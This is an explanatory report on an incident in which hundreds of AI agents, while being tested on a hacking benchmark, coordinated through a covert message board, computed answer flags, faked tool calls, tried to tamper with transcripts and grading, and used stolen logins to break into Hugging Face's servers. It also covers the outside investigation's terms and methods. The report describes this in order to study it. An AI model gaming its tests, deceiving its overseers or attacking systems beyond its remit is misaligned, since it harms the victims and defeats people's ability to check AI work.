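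The bigger disagreement is over how many agents attacked. Hugging Face's timeline describes the work of "an autonomous AI agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. Hugging Face's first disclosure did mention a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but the company took them to be the tools of a single attacker that kept losing its workspace, rebuilding its software and picking up where it had left off.

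This reading was reasonable from Hugging Face's side, because the same credentials and tools kept turning up in new sandboxes and the company could not see the message board the agents used to share them. OpenAI's records show separate test runs repeating one another's methods and reusing what others had stolen. When Hugging Face writes that the agent "repeatedly returned to earlier leads", the activity probably often came from a different agent trying something it had read about on the board.

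The number of agents matters a great deal for judging what the models can do, though it doesn't affect which files they took or which passwords Hugging Face had to change. A single agent that keeps up a campaign for days, despite repeatedly losing its workspace, needs a different ability from hundreds of agents that each do a small part and leave notes for the next.

### What the record reveals about motives

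By 16 July, Hugging Face had recovered records of thousands of the attackers' actions but still could not tell who had started the attack. It guessed that the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 20 July, Delangue told Fortune that the company had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved, but no humans had initiated it. The logs showed that nobody was directing the individual steps, but they would have looked much the same if a criminal had set the agents going and walked away.

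Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He pointed out that whenever it sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This is good evidence that the agents did not destroy anything by that route. It is weaker evidence that they were careful, because an intruder can also use a simulated command to check whether it has permission to run the real one.

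Hugging Face reasonably concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, because they had targeted datasets connected with the benchmarks and the logs included answers they had submitted. Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An agent with that motive would have searched the same servers and downloaded many of the same files.

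## How METR and Redwood Research investigated

Server records were not enough to determine what the agents wanted. The agents' messages and written reasoning could reveal more, but OpenAI held nearly all of that material. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt read some of it. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked for the analysis. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

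### The questions

The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, did OpenAI use them internally or only test them, and were any of them not meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' main actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change over time?
5. Did agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
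6. Did separate agents collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published a day earlier in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It had an interest in the answer, since a badly designed test would take some of the blame off the model, but the question was fair because so many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible.

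METR had also proposed three questions that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. Wijk and colleagues could not discuss whether agents had hacked other targets unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, so the lack of other victims in their report is not evidence that there were none.

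OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first became an administrator of Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates make sense for a study of that one attack, but they leave out the notes that agents wrote in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Readers complained about this on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One asked in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* why no outsider was investigating how agents had come to control OpenAI's own clusters. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

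### The terms

METR took no payment, but the investigators used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using, so they could not do experiments such as giving the model the same task with a different prompt. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask OpenAI staff to retrieve data for them. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

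OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general account of the scope and terms. It removed details of the research model, as well as the size of the agents' budgets and how often their containers reset. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

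OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they also worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They say they still stand by their conclusions.

One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI had broad control over the text and can decide whether to invite METR back. Given the footnote, it seems hard to rule out an effect on wording and emphasis. The main findings seem intact, though, and many of them are embarrassing for OpenAI.

 

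OpenAI justified most of the removals as protecting its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at a policy research nonprofit, rejects that as a reason to restrict access. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that inspectors are given access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Her comparison applies best to the locked model and the excluded dates. For the week they studied, the investigators saw complete reasoning but were limited in what they could publish.

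The two reports of 26 August are also not fully independent. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and both reports rest on OpenAI's records. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than the match between OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators' evidence grew a great deal between the first visit and the last:

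| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A quarter to a third of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files, which agents had to split up to post. Wijk and colleagues pieced together about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They decoded roughly 4,500 of the files but opened far fewer. The same part of Artifactory held another 18.8 million entries, which they sampled with the help of an OpenAI researcher. More than 90% of these seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks, though they did not look like messages. Less than 5% looked like ordinary use of a package server.

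OpenAI staff had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search finds agents carrying out an attack but can easily miss those that planned it or built the tools. The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their draft of 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said it would take too long to assemble, and the investigators agreed to continue without it as long as they could describe the gaps.

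On the second visit, the investigators began to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. They learned more about how agents reasoned about ethics, but still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. The matching also showed that most of the agents behind the attack were missing from their data, which they reported in their draft of 7 August. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, got a similar result, and invited them back to work with a fuller set.

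OpenAI assembled the new set with a much simpler search, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location in Artifactory followed by the two letters agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule leaves little room for anyone to pick convenient cases, but it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board.

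The larger set helped the investigators correct some basic misunderstandings. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually a name, usually that of an agent that gave hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators could now also see what the writers and readers of each message were doing at the time, which let them sort messages by project.

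The investigators discovered on this third visit that agents had faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. This meant they could not fully trust the transcripts, which were their main evidence. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they would not have been able to detect a good enough fake.

### How complete the final set was

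To check the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. An analysis agent then searched all the transcripts for the action that had written each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent, or a script the agent had left running, but not the action itself. It could not trace one message at all. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, probably because one message from a leftover script appears in two categories.)

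So 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the dataset. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the tens of thousands of other messages, and a 95% confidence interval puts a number on it. Let *p* be the true share of messages that come from agents in the dataset. The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which a result as good as 99 or 100 out of 100 would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

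*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025

The sample supports coverage of about 94.6% or more, and the best single estimate is 99%. Wijk and colleagues write "well over 95%", which is probably right but slightly more than the sample supports.

The same calculation for the 93 exact matches gives a range of about 86% to 97%, which fits the investigators' estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity. Some transcripts stop too early, and others have gaps because a container reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the record of what it had just done. In two of the 100 cases, an agent had written the message in a period that a reset later erased. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased the records of 3 to 4% of the agents' activity.

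The earlier set of 285 transcripts covered a far smaller share of the messages. In a similar sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. Because 15 messages are too few for a precise estimate, OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for some it had missed.

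A sample of messages gives more weight to agents that posted a lot. An agent that read the board every hour but wrote one message would hardly affect the result, and one that only read would not affect it at all. The analysis agent was also told to keep trying creative methods when a search failed, which reduces misses but may lead to more false matches.

The check also covers only the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. Agents communicated elsewhere too, for instance through datasets on Hugging Face's site, but the investigators' searches suggest that these messages were a small minority.

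### Reading by machine

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. At one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take three full-time readers more than ten years, and many were several times that long. The analysis agents often managed hierarchies of other agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. Cybersecurity filters hindered the work at first, as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version of the model without them.

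Much of the evidence comes from what the investigators call classifier sweeps. In a sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol reads every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour. It lists the most relevant entries in each piece, explains them and rates their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then reads the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, goes back to some of the transcripts, and writes a summary. The investigators read the summaries and checked some examples by hand.

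They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Four looked for attacks on Hugging Face, attacks on others along the way, messages outside the main board, and attempts to change or delete messages on it. Three looked at large joint projects, team structures, and help for other agents. The remaining five looked for deception of humans, evasion of security checks, tampering with transcripts, manipulation of the chain of thought, and attempts to warn people. The figure of about 700 attackers is a model's count from the sweep for attacks on Hugging Face.

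The investigators had little time to use some of the results. They did not read much of the analysis on joint projects or team structures, and their examples of agents evading security checks come from the older set of 285 transcripts. Their finding that agents knew the attack was out of bounds is based on 10 to 30 transcripts.

Sweeps can also miss cases. An early sweep for deception did not pick up the faked tool calls. A later sweep designed to find them led investigators to 96 transcripts but missed at least one case they already knew about, so 96 is a minimum. Results also depend on the criteria used. The final sweep classed at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser criteria gave about 50%.

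#### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To work out which agents had influenced which, the investigators looked for places where a transcript showed the time, for example because an agent had run a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the actual time.

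The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. The order of events hours apart is therefore fairly reliable. It is much less reliable near the start or end of a transcript, or where an agent rarely saw a clock.

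#### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight what mattered. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors, and think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of them.

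The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent describing this failed to make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

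This kind of bias affects judgements about motives much more than counts of messages or files, which anyone with the data can check with an ordinary search. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is especially vulnerable, because a sympathetic reader would tend to reach it whether or not it was true. The investigators also warn that the analysis agents may have made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

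The analysis agents might even have lied, since they ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack and read transcripts full of agents helping one another to cheat. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but are not confident they would have caught one. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, calls it a paradox that people may need powerful AI to investigate powerful AI.

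Spot checks offer limited protection. The investigators read many board messages and some randomly chosen stretches of transcript, but analysis agents had picked out most of the passages they read. Reading those passages could reveal a misleading quotation but not evidence that the agents had left out. OpenAI researchers were running separate monitors for severe deception and said they had found nothing notable, though that work was unfinished.

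Readers on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used a model from another company, or an open-weight one. OpenAI might well have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own machines. Even a partial second reading by a model that had no part in the attack would have made collusion easier to rule out.

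## How cheating on a test led to an attack on a company

Wijk and colleagues could tell from the transcripts what the agents were trying to do at each step between 8 and 13 July. One agent could not solve its task and asked for help, which led to the attack.

### A request for ideas

The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its ExploitGym task. On the afternoon of 8 July, while searching Artifactory for leaked code or anything else it could use, it noticed that it could create folders there. It made several test folders to see whether this would help it cheat. By the evening it had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same server, and reasoned, "Could communicate via cache names!"

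At around 23:00 UTC the agent created a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". "No consumer" meant no other code used the faulty output. The agent was asking for advice on one task, hoping that another agent had the same or a similar task.

Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier in a different part of Artifactory, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. The new board grew much faster. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 apparently thought that the others had all had the idea of messaging at the same time, and did not realise that they were copying it.

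Most of these agents were stuck too. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, while its developers consider 30 to 40% impossible. OpenAI's figure is probably lower because its scorer accepted any correct flag, so an agent could "solve" an impossible task by some other route.

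### Flags that the agents thought they could not use

Agents on the board soon worked out how to get the flag for any task without breaking into anything. The test generated its flags with a hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC. This is a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a string that looks random:

flag = HMAC(seed, details of the task)

The seed is the secret key needed to predict the flag, and anyone who has it can compute the flag in a moment. Less than an hour after PHASEONE10841's first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that the test was using the benchmark's default seed. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted the real flag from its own target and found it matched the computed one. Wijk and colleagues say the agents had this universal cheat within four hours. A message on the smaller board mentions the same trick, but it is unclear which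 board had it first.

The agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the computed flag. But they expected the judge from the ExploitGym paper to read their transcripts. Wang and colleagues designed that judge to also fail runs that copy a known public exploit. The agents called this kind of scorer "causal" because it would check what had caused the flag to appear. They also expected it to look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript, a detail they seem to have added themselves.

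An agent that had already seen its flag by an illegitimate route, such as by computing it, called itself "poisoned". Even if it later staged a convincing break-in, the imagined judge would find the flag in the earlier entries and disqualify the run. Agents therefore warned newcomers not to look at the computed flag for their own task, and many reasoned about how to avoid seeing it. Those that had seen it thought they had little left to lose, which later made them willing to take part in risky experiments.

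The agents already believed there was a judge, so they would have had the same reasons to look for a way around it if OpenAI had included one. Their mistake therefore does not mean that OpenAI caused the attack by leaving the judge out. Telling the agents that only the flag counted might have prevented most of what followed, but the test would then have measured very little, because any agent on the board could have passed without hacking its target.

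### Three ways to fool the imagined judge

In the board's first hours, most messages were about solving tasks properly, although the agents were not supposed to help one another. By 10 July, most were about tricking the scorer.

Much of this work began with a second agent, which joined on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed the rest of its name. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes and explained that the board could compute flags but could not use them. PHASEONE[big] was also poisoned, so it needed a way to make a break-in look legitimate, even on an impossible task, and a way to hide that it had already seen its flag. It and the agents it recruited tried three approaches.

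| Approach | Could it fake a legitimate break-in? | Could it hide an earlier look at the flag? | Progress by 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the target with an easier version | Yes | No | Agents built easier versions and apparently stored some on Artifactory, but no target is known to have loaded one |
| Tamper with transcripts and logs | Yes | Only by changing past entries | Agents faked some new tool calls but are not known to have changed past entries |
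| Tamper with the grading | Yes | Yes | Agents learned part of the command that starts the scorer but found no general way to fool it |

From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, these projects made up most of the activity on the board.

#### Replacing the target

If a task was impossible, the agents could try to make it possible. For many target programs, they built modified versions that an agent could break into through the specified flaw. An agent that attacked one of these versions would leave a transcript containing a real exploit.

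The agents had difficulty getting the test to run the modified program because the targets ran on separate machines that the agents did not control. They aimed to put their versions on Artifactory and have the targets load them after a restart. At around 17:00 on 9 July, an agent posted code for putting chosen programs on the server. This was the most important post on the board by Wijk and colleagues' measure of how much a message changed what its readers did.

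The agents then needed a restart. Some crashed their own targets, hoping the modified program would start instead, although they would almost certainly fail their own task if this didn't work.

It is uncertain whether this plan could have worked. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to study it and thought the targets might never load programs from that part of Artifactory. OpenAI, which knows its own system better, takes the plan more seriously. It says a restarted target could have automatically loaded the doctored program that an agent stored on the server on 9 July, so a single restart might have been enough for the plan to work.

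#### Tampering with records

Agents also tried to change what the judge would read. They learned to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, which could in principle have let them fake a break-in. This didn't help poisoned agents, because the transcript would still show that they had already looked at the flag. They needed to change those earlier entries, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had managed this by 13 July.

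#### Tampering with the grading

Controlling the scorer would have solved both problems, but the agents knew little about it. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so the agent could not observe it.

An agent called 49903 saw that the message board offered a way around this. Before submitting, an agent could leave a small script that reported to the board when a program read the flag. Submitting ended the agent's run, so it gained nothing from this, but other agents could learn from the report. Early on 11 July, after many false alarms and failures, one of these scripts revealed the start of the exact command that ran the scorer.

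Agent 49903 itself had planned a more ambitious attempt to interfere with the grading. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the computed flag had an over 90% chance of being right and that interfering had an over 10% chance of ruining the run, so it deleted its script. If it then submitted the computed flag, it will have passed, but Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what agents finally submitted.

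### The turn to Hugging Face

The agents could not see how their own runs were graded, but records of other agents' runs might show how a scorer behaved. Around 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across such records on Hugging Face. They were in a dataset of runs by Z.ai's GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login.

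According to OpenAI, agents were already trying to fetch material related to their tasks from Hugging Face on 8 July and asking on the board for public files. Earlier, in training on 13 May, an agent that was missing a file guessed that its exercise came from Hugging Face, searched the site, and used a login token that a user had exposed.

At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c took up the search, apparently assigned by another agent, MARB051. 38148c quickly found two working logins, probably the first of the 14 that OpenAI counts for that day.

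For the rest of 10 July, agents mostly tried to get the data by asking the owners of private datasets for access. Some asked through other people's accounts, which they were using without permission. A few owners agreed, and others did not answer. Some agents tried to open their own accounts, apparently without success, and Hugging Face rejected some requests as coming from bots. The agents had not yet broken into the company's servers.

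At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent 38148c uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return some of its own files. "BOOM! It works", it wrote. Until then the agents had been trying to read particular datasets, but now they had a way into the company's production systems. Another agent repeated the trick and posted instructions. MARB051 had been working on a way to insert code into the scorer, but it judged this discovery more important, so it dropped that project and set up a place on the board for work on Hugging Face.

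The switch took a few hours. By 06:00 the share of agents taking part was climbing fast, and more agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour. Activity jumped again around noon, when hundreds of agents tried to run their own commands on the servers. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 succeeded, and it later became one of the attack's main coordinators.

PHASEONE[big] joined in with its own plan, which depended on Hugging Face's systems being connected in some way to the machines that ran the ExploitGym targets. Agents could then finally load their easier versions. The instructions it wrote described the two as probably separate, and the agents it sent to look found no connection. It then seems to have dropped the plan, although its run ended soon afterwards and it may just have used up its budget.

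#### How many agents joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. That is at least 480 agents, so up to about 220 of the roughly 700 attackers came from outside this group. Many of these were probably newcomers, since agents that found the board during the attack joined in very soon afterwards. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never took part, and many of those had probably stopped running before 11 July.

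The 533 agents counted as taking part include some that only helped to prepare the attack, for instance by searching for leaked logins, and others may have joined only briefly. The agents' messages are a better measure of how far the attack took over. At 16:00 on 11 July, most communication on the board concerned Hugging Face, as did about 90% of the messages that the analysis agents had rated very important.

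The agents may have rushed to Hugging Face partly because their other projects had stalled. They had easier targets but could not load them, their fake tool calls did not help poisoned agents, and they had only a fragment of the command that ran the scorer. On Hugging Face, they had a working method that any of them could copy from the board.

#### Why the attack faded

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, including JAN183411. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. An outside process probably stopped them, because the agents had not discussed a coming deadline and two groups that had started at different times ended together. Wijk and colleagues did not read the ends of these transcripts to check this explanation.

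The attack continued with fewer agents for another day and a half. Hugging Face recovered about half as many actions from 12 July as from the day before, which fits the loss of so many attackers. The agents also seem to have become less interested because they weren't finding useful information about the scorer. When Hugging Face closed off its systems on 13 July, one of the remaining agents thought the error meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the board that its login no longer worked. By then agents had gone back to attacking Artifactory.

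Most of the agents that stopped on 12 July probably never submitted an answer, and nobody knows whether they would have found a way to fool the judge they imagined. The sudden stop may have spared Hugging Face further damage, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI is known to have stopped the runs in response to the attack. OpenAI did not yet know about it, and Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's machines.

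### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. They recorded every reason an agent gave, so an agent that gave several reasons counted several times.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
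| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, an average of between three and four reasons per agent. Only 3 of the 100 agents didn't mention the top reason and 11 didn't mention the second, so at least 86 mentioned both, and very few were after only answers or only the scorer.

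The analysis agents also picked a main motive for each transcript. They judged that about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and that about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

These figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they warn that there may be errors. The two leading motives are also hard to separate. A record of another agent's run might contain a working exploit and might also show how a scorer had judged that run, so an agent looking for such records could want either. If the analysis agents had put 16 of the 60 in the wrong group, looking for solutions and records would have been the most common motive.

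The sample also covers only one hour, after the break-in method had been posted on the board. It is good evidence about why later agents joined, but it includes few, if any, of the agents that started looking for a way into Hugging Face on 9 and 10 July.

### Were they after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI writes in its August report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In July, Hugging Face had similarly inferred that the agent thought the site might hold the benchmark's "models, datasets, and reference solutions", according to the summary that Schneier quotes. Fortune also reported that the agents were looking for answers. But Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents cared more about how the scorer worked than about finding answers.

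Three points support Wijk and colleagues without relying on the analysis agents' classifications. First, the agents could already compute the flag for any task, so a stolen list of flags would have been useless to them. Second, many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so as they saw it there was no legitimate solution to steal. Third, if the judge they imagined worked as Wang and colleagues describe, it would have rejected runs that copied a known exploit, so an agent that stole one would still have had to hide where it came from.

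Besides the benchmark files that agents took, some other evidence also supports OpenAI and Hugging Face's account. A minority of agents on the board had tasks that other models had solved, and a stolen solution could have helped them. JAN183411, whose break-in opened up the rest of Hugging Face's network, was looking for hidden records of other agents' attempts at its exact task. "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration", it reasoned, which sounds more like a search for ideas about the task than for clues about the scorer.

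On balance, Wijk and colleagues' reading fits most of the attackers better, because it explains why agents that already had their flags still attacked, which the search for answers does not. It doesn't fit all of them, because the agents' aims varied. Wijk and colleagues write that many had no clear idea how the attack would help and mainly hoped to find something interesting to share with the board.

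The distinction affects how worrying the attack looks. Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and a company can make it harder by keeping solutions out of reach. Agents that study a scorer to deceive it are undermining people's ability to check what an AI has done, and they could use the same skills against other checks. OpenAI reports that the models tried to erase or alter their records and interfere with the evaluator, but it treats those attempts separately from the attack on Hugging Face. In the transcripts the two are connected, since agents such as MARB051 went straight from trying to tamper with the scorer to breaking into Hugging Face.

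## How 1,200 agents worked together on the message board

Hundreds of agents could turn to Hugging Face within hours because they read about one another's discoveries on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, though not all at the same time. The 53 agents that posted in the first three hours wrote about 22 messages each. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

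### What the agents posted

Agents usually began a message with a label such as ASK, ANSWER or RESULT. Wijk and colleagues used these labels to sort the messages from 7 to 13 July.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and answers | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
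| Automatic reports from agents' scripts | 3,115 | 4% |

These add up to 70,288 messages. The investigators' lower figure of about 63,000 matches the first three rows alone.

The agents also shared at least 5,161 files, which took up nearly a million entries. Each message was a folder name, and folder names must be short, so agents had to split files into pieces and post each piece as a separate folder. The average file needed almost 190 pieces. Most files were compressed archives, and many of the others were program code. In the full copy of the board, which runs to 19 July, nearly a quarter of the files were incomplete or damaged.

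The labels are only a rough guide to what a message was for. The first row includes greetings, thanks and apologies, but also some orders. For example, PHASEONE[big], one of the main coordinators, told other agents to search Hugging Face's network for a link to their targets and labelled the message a reply. So the true share of coordination is probably higher than 5%.

Agents often answered one another. At least 24,778 messages, more than a third of the total, were replies that named a sender or a recipient. Wijk and colleagues think their strict search missed many other replies. In one exchange, an agent called 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for a working exploit against an image decoder. LIBRAW42535 replied that its own exploit was for different software, but offered to review 9180's work if 9180 sent the exact version and some other details.

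### One message, decoded

On the evening of 9 July an agent called AIC71C posted a message to another agent. It was a single folder name, with underscores in place of spaces. These are its parts in order:

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zz | Agents put these letters first because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so messages appeared above everything else on the server |
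| NOTE | The type of message |
| AIC71C_TO66040 | From agent AIC71C to agent 66040 |
| OS2113 | Apparently the time, 21:13 UTC, which is when AIC71C created the folder it mentions next |
| created_root_zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET | "I have made a mailbox for myself at the top level of the board." RESET is probably the subject |
| please_post_shim_result_as_child_if_convenient | "Please put your result in a folder inside it." A shim is a small program placed between two others |
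| rootlisting14MB | The reason for the request: the list of everything at the top level had grown to 14 megabytes |
| HOLD_ours | HOLD usually asked others to wait or leave something alone. What "ours" refers to is unclear |

Other agents usually understood messages like this at once, even when the text seemed to leave out most of the context. Wijk and colleagues suggest the agents could fill in the gaps because they ran on the same or similar models and were working on the same or similar tasks.

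### From names to signatures

Agents gave themselves names on the first evening, often based on their tasks. PHASEONE10841, for example, combined the name of its target program with the number of its assigned bug. Agents with the same task could add different letters, as 23619B and 23619E apparently did. The names let agents address questions to one another and reply. They started sharing files in pieces the next morning.

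AIC71C's mailbox was the first clear attempt to deal with the overcrowded list, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same problem and thought of the same solution, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A few minutes after that, it tried to reply to 23619B through a mailbox that 23619B had never made. 23619B first used 23619E's mailbox about five hours after it was created. About three hours later, another agent looked at a third mailbox, which was seven minutes old, and decided to copy it, the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted 19,504 messages using mailboxes.

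Agents also invented other things more than once. The main message board was the second one they made, and at least three agents seem to have found ways to fake tool calls before GSTX[big] posted the version that others adopted. That version may have spread because GSTX[big] supplied ready-made code with instructions.

Repeated inventions like these are less surprising among copies of one model facing the same problem than they would be among people. The internal research model may also have learned some of these habits from earlier boards during training. OpenAI says the agents' later system was more structured, with ways to categorise messages and settle conflicts.

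#### Owners, holds and vetoes

Many agents could change the same files, so they needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could become the "owner" of a file or a job. It could post HOLD to make others wait, or announce a plan and give them time to post a VETO. GO meant approval. AIC71C's message shows HOLD was in use by the evening of 9 July.

In one case these rules worked well. A team had stored an easier version of a target program on Artifactory, and only one agent, which the team called B, was supposed to write to it. The program disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked up how the team had handled a similar emergency, tested its copy and announced a countdown to uploading it. No one vetoed this, so D uploaded the program. B later returned, thanked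 D and agreed to leave the file alone.

#### Signed messages

Anyone could post under any name. At around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating attacks on Artifactory that day, responded by announcing that future GO messages would need a digital signature.

To sign messages, an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and posts the other. It uses the secret key and the message to compute a code, here 86 characters long, which it adds to the end of the message. Other agents can check the code with the posted key but cannot produce a valid one. A valid code proves only that the signer is the same agent that first posted the key under that name, not that the agent had a right to the name.

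CDA23 posted its key at 07:33, and 18 other agents had posted theirs by 09:51. Together they signed 429 messages that day, including 90 from CDA23. Some agents checked the signatures properly, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. After 13 July, a new group of agents found the old board and started signing messages too.

### The coordinator PHASEONE[big]

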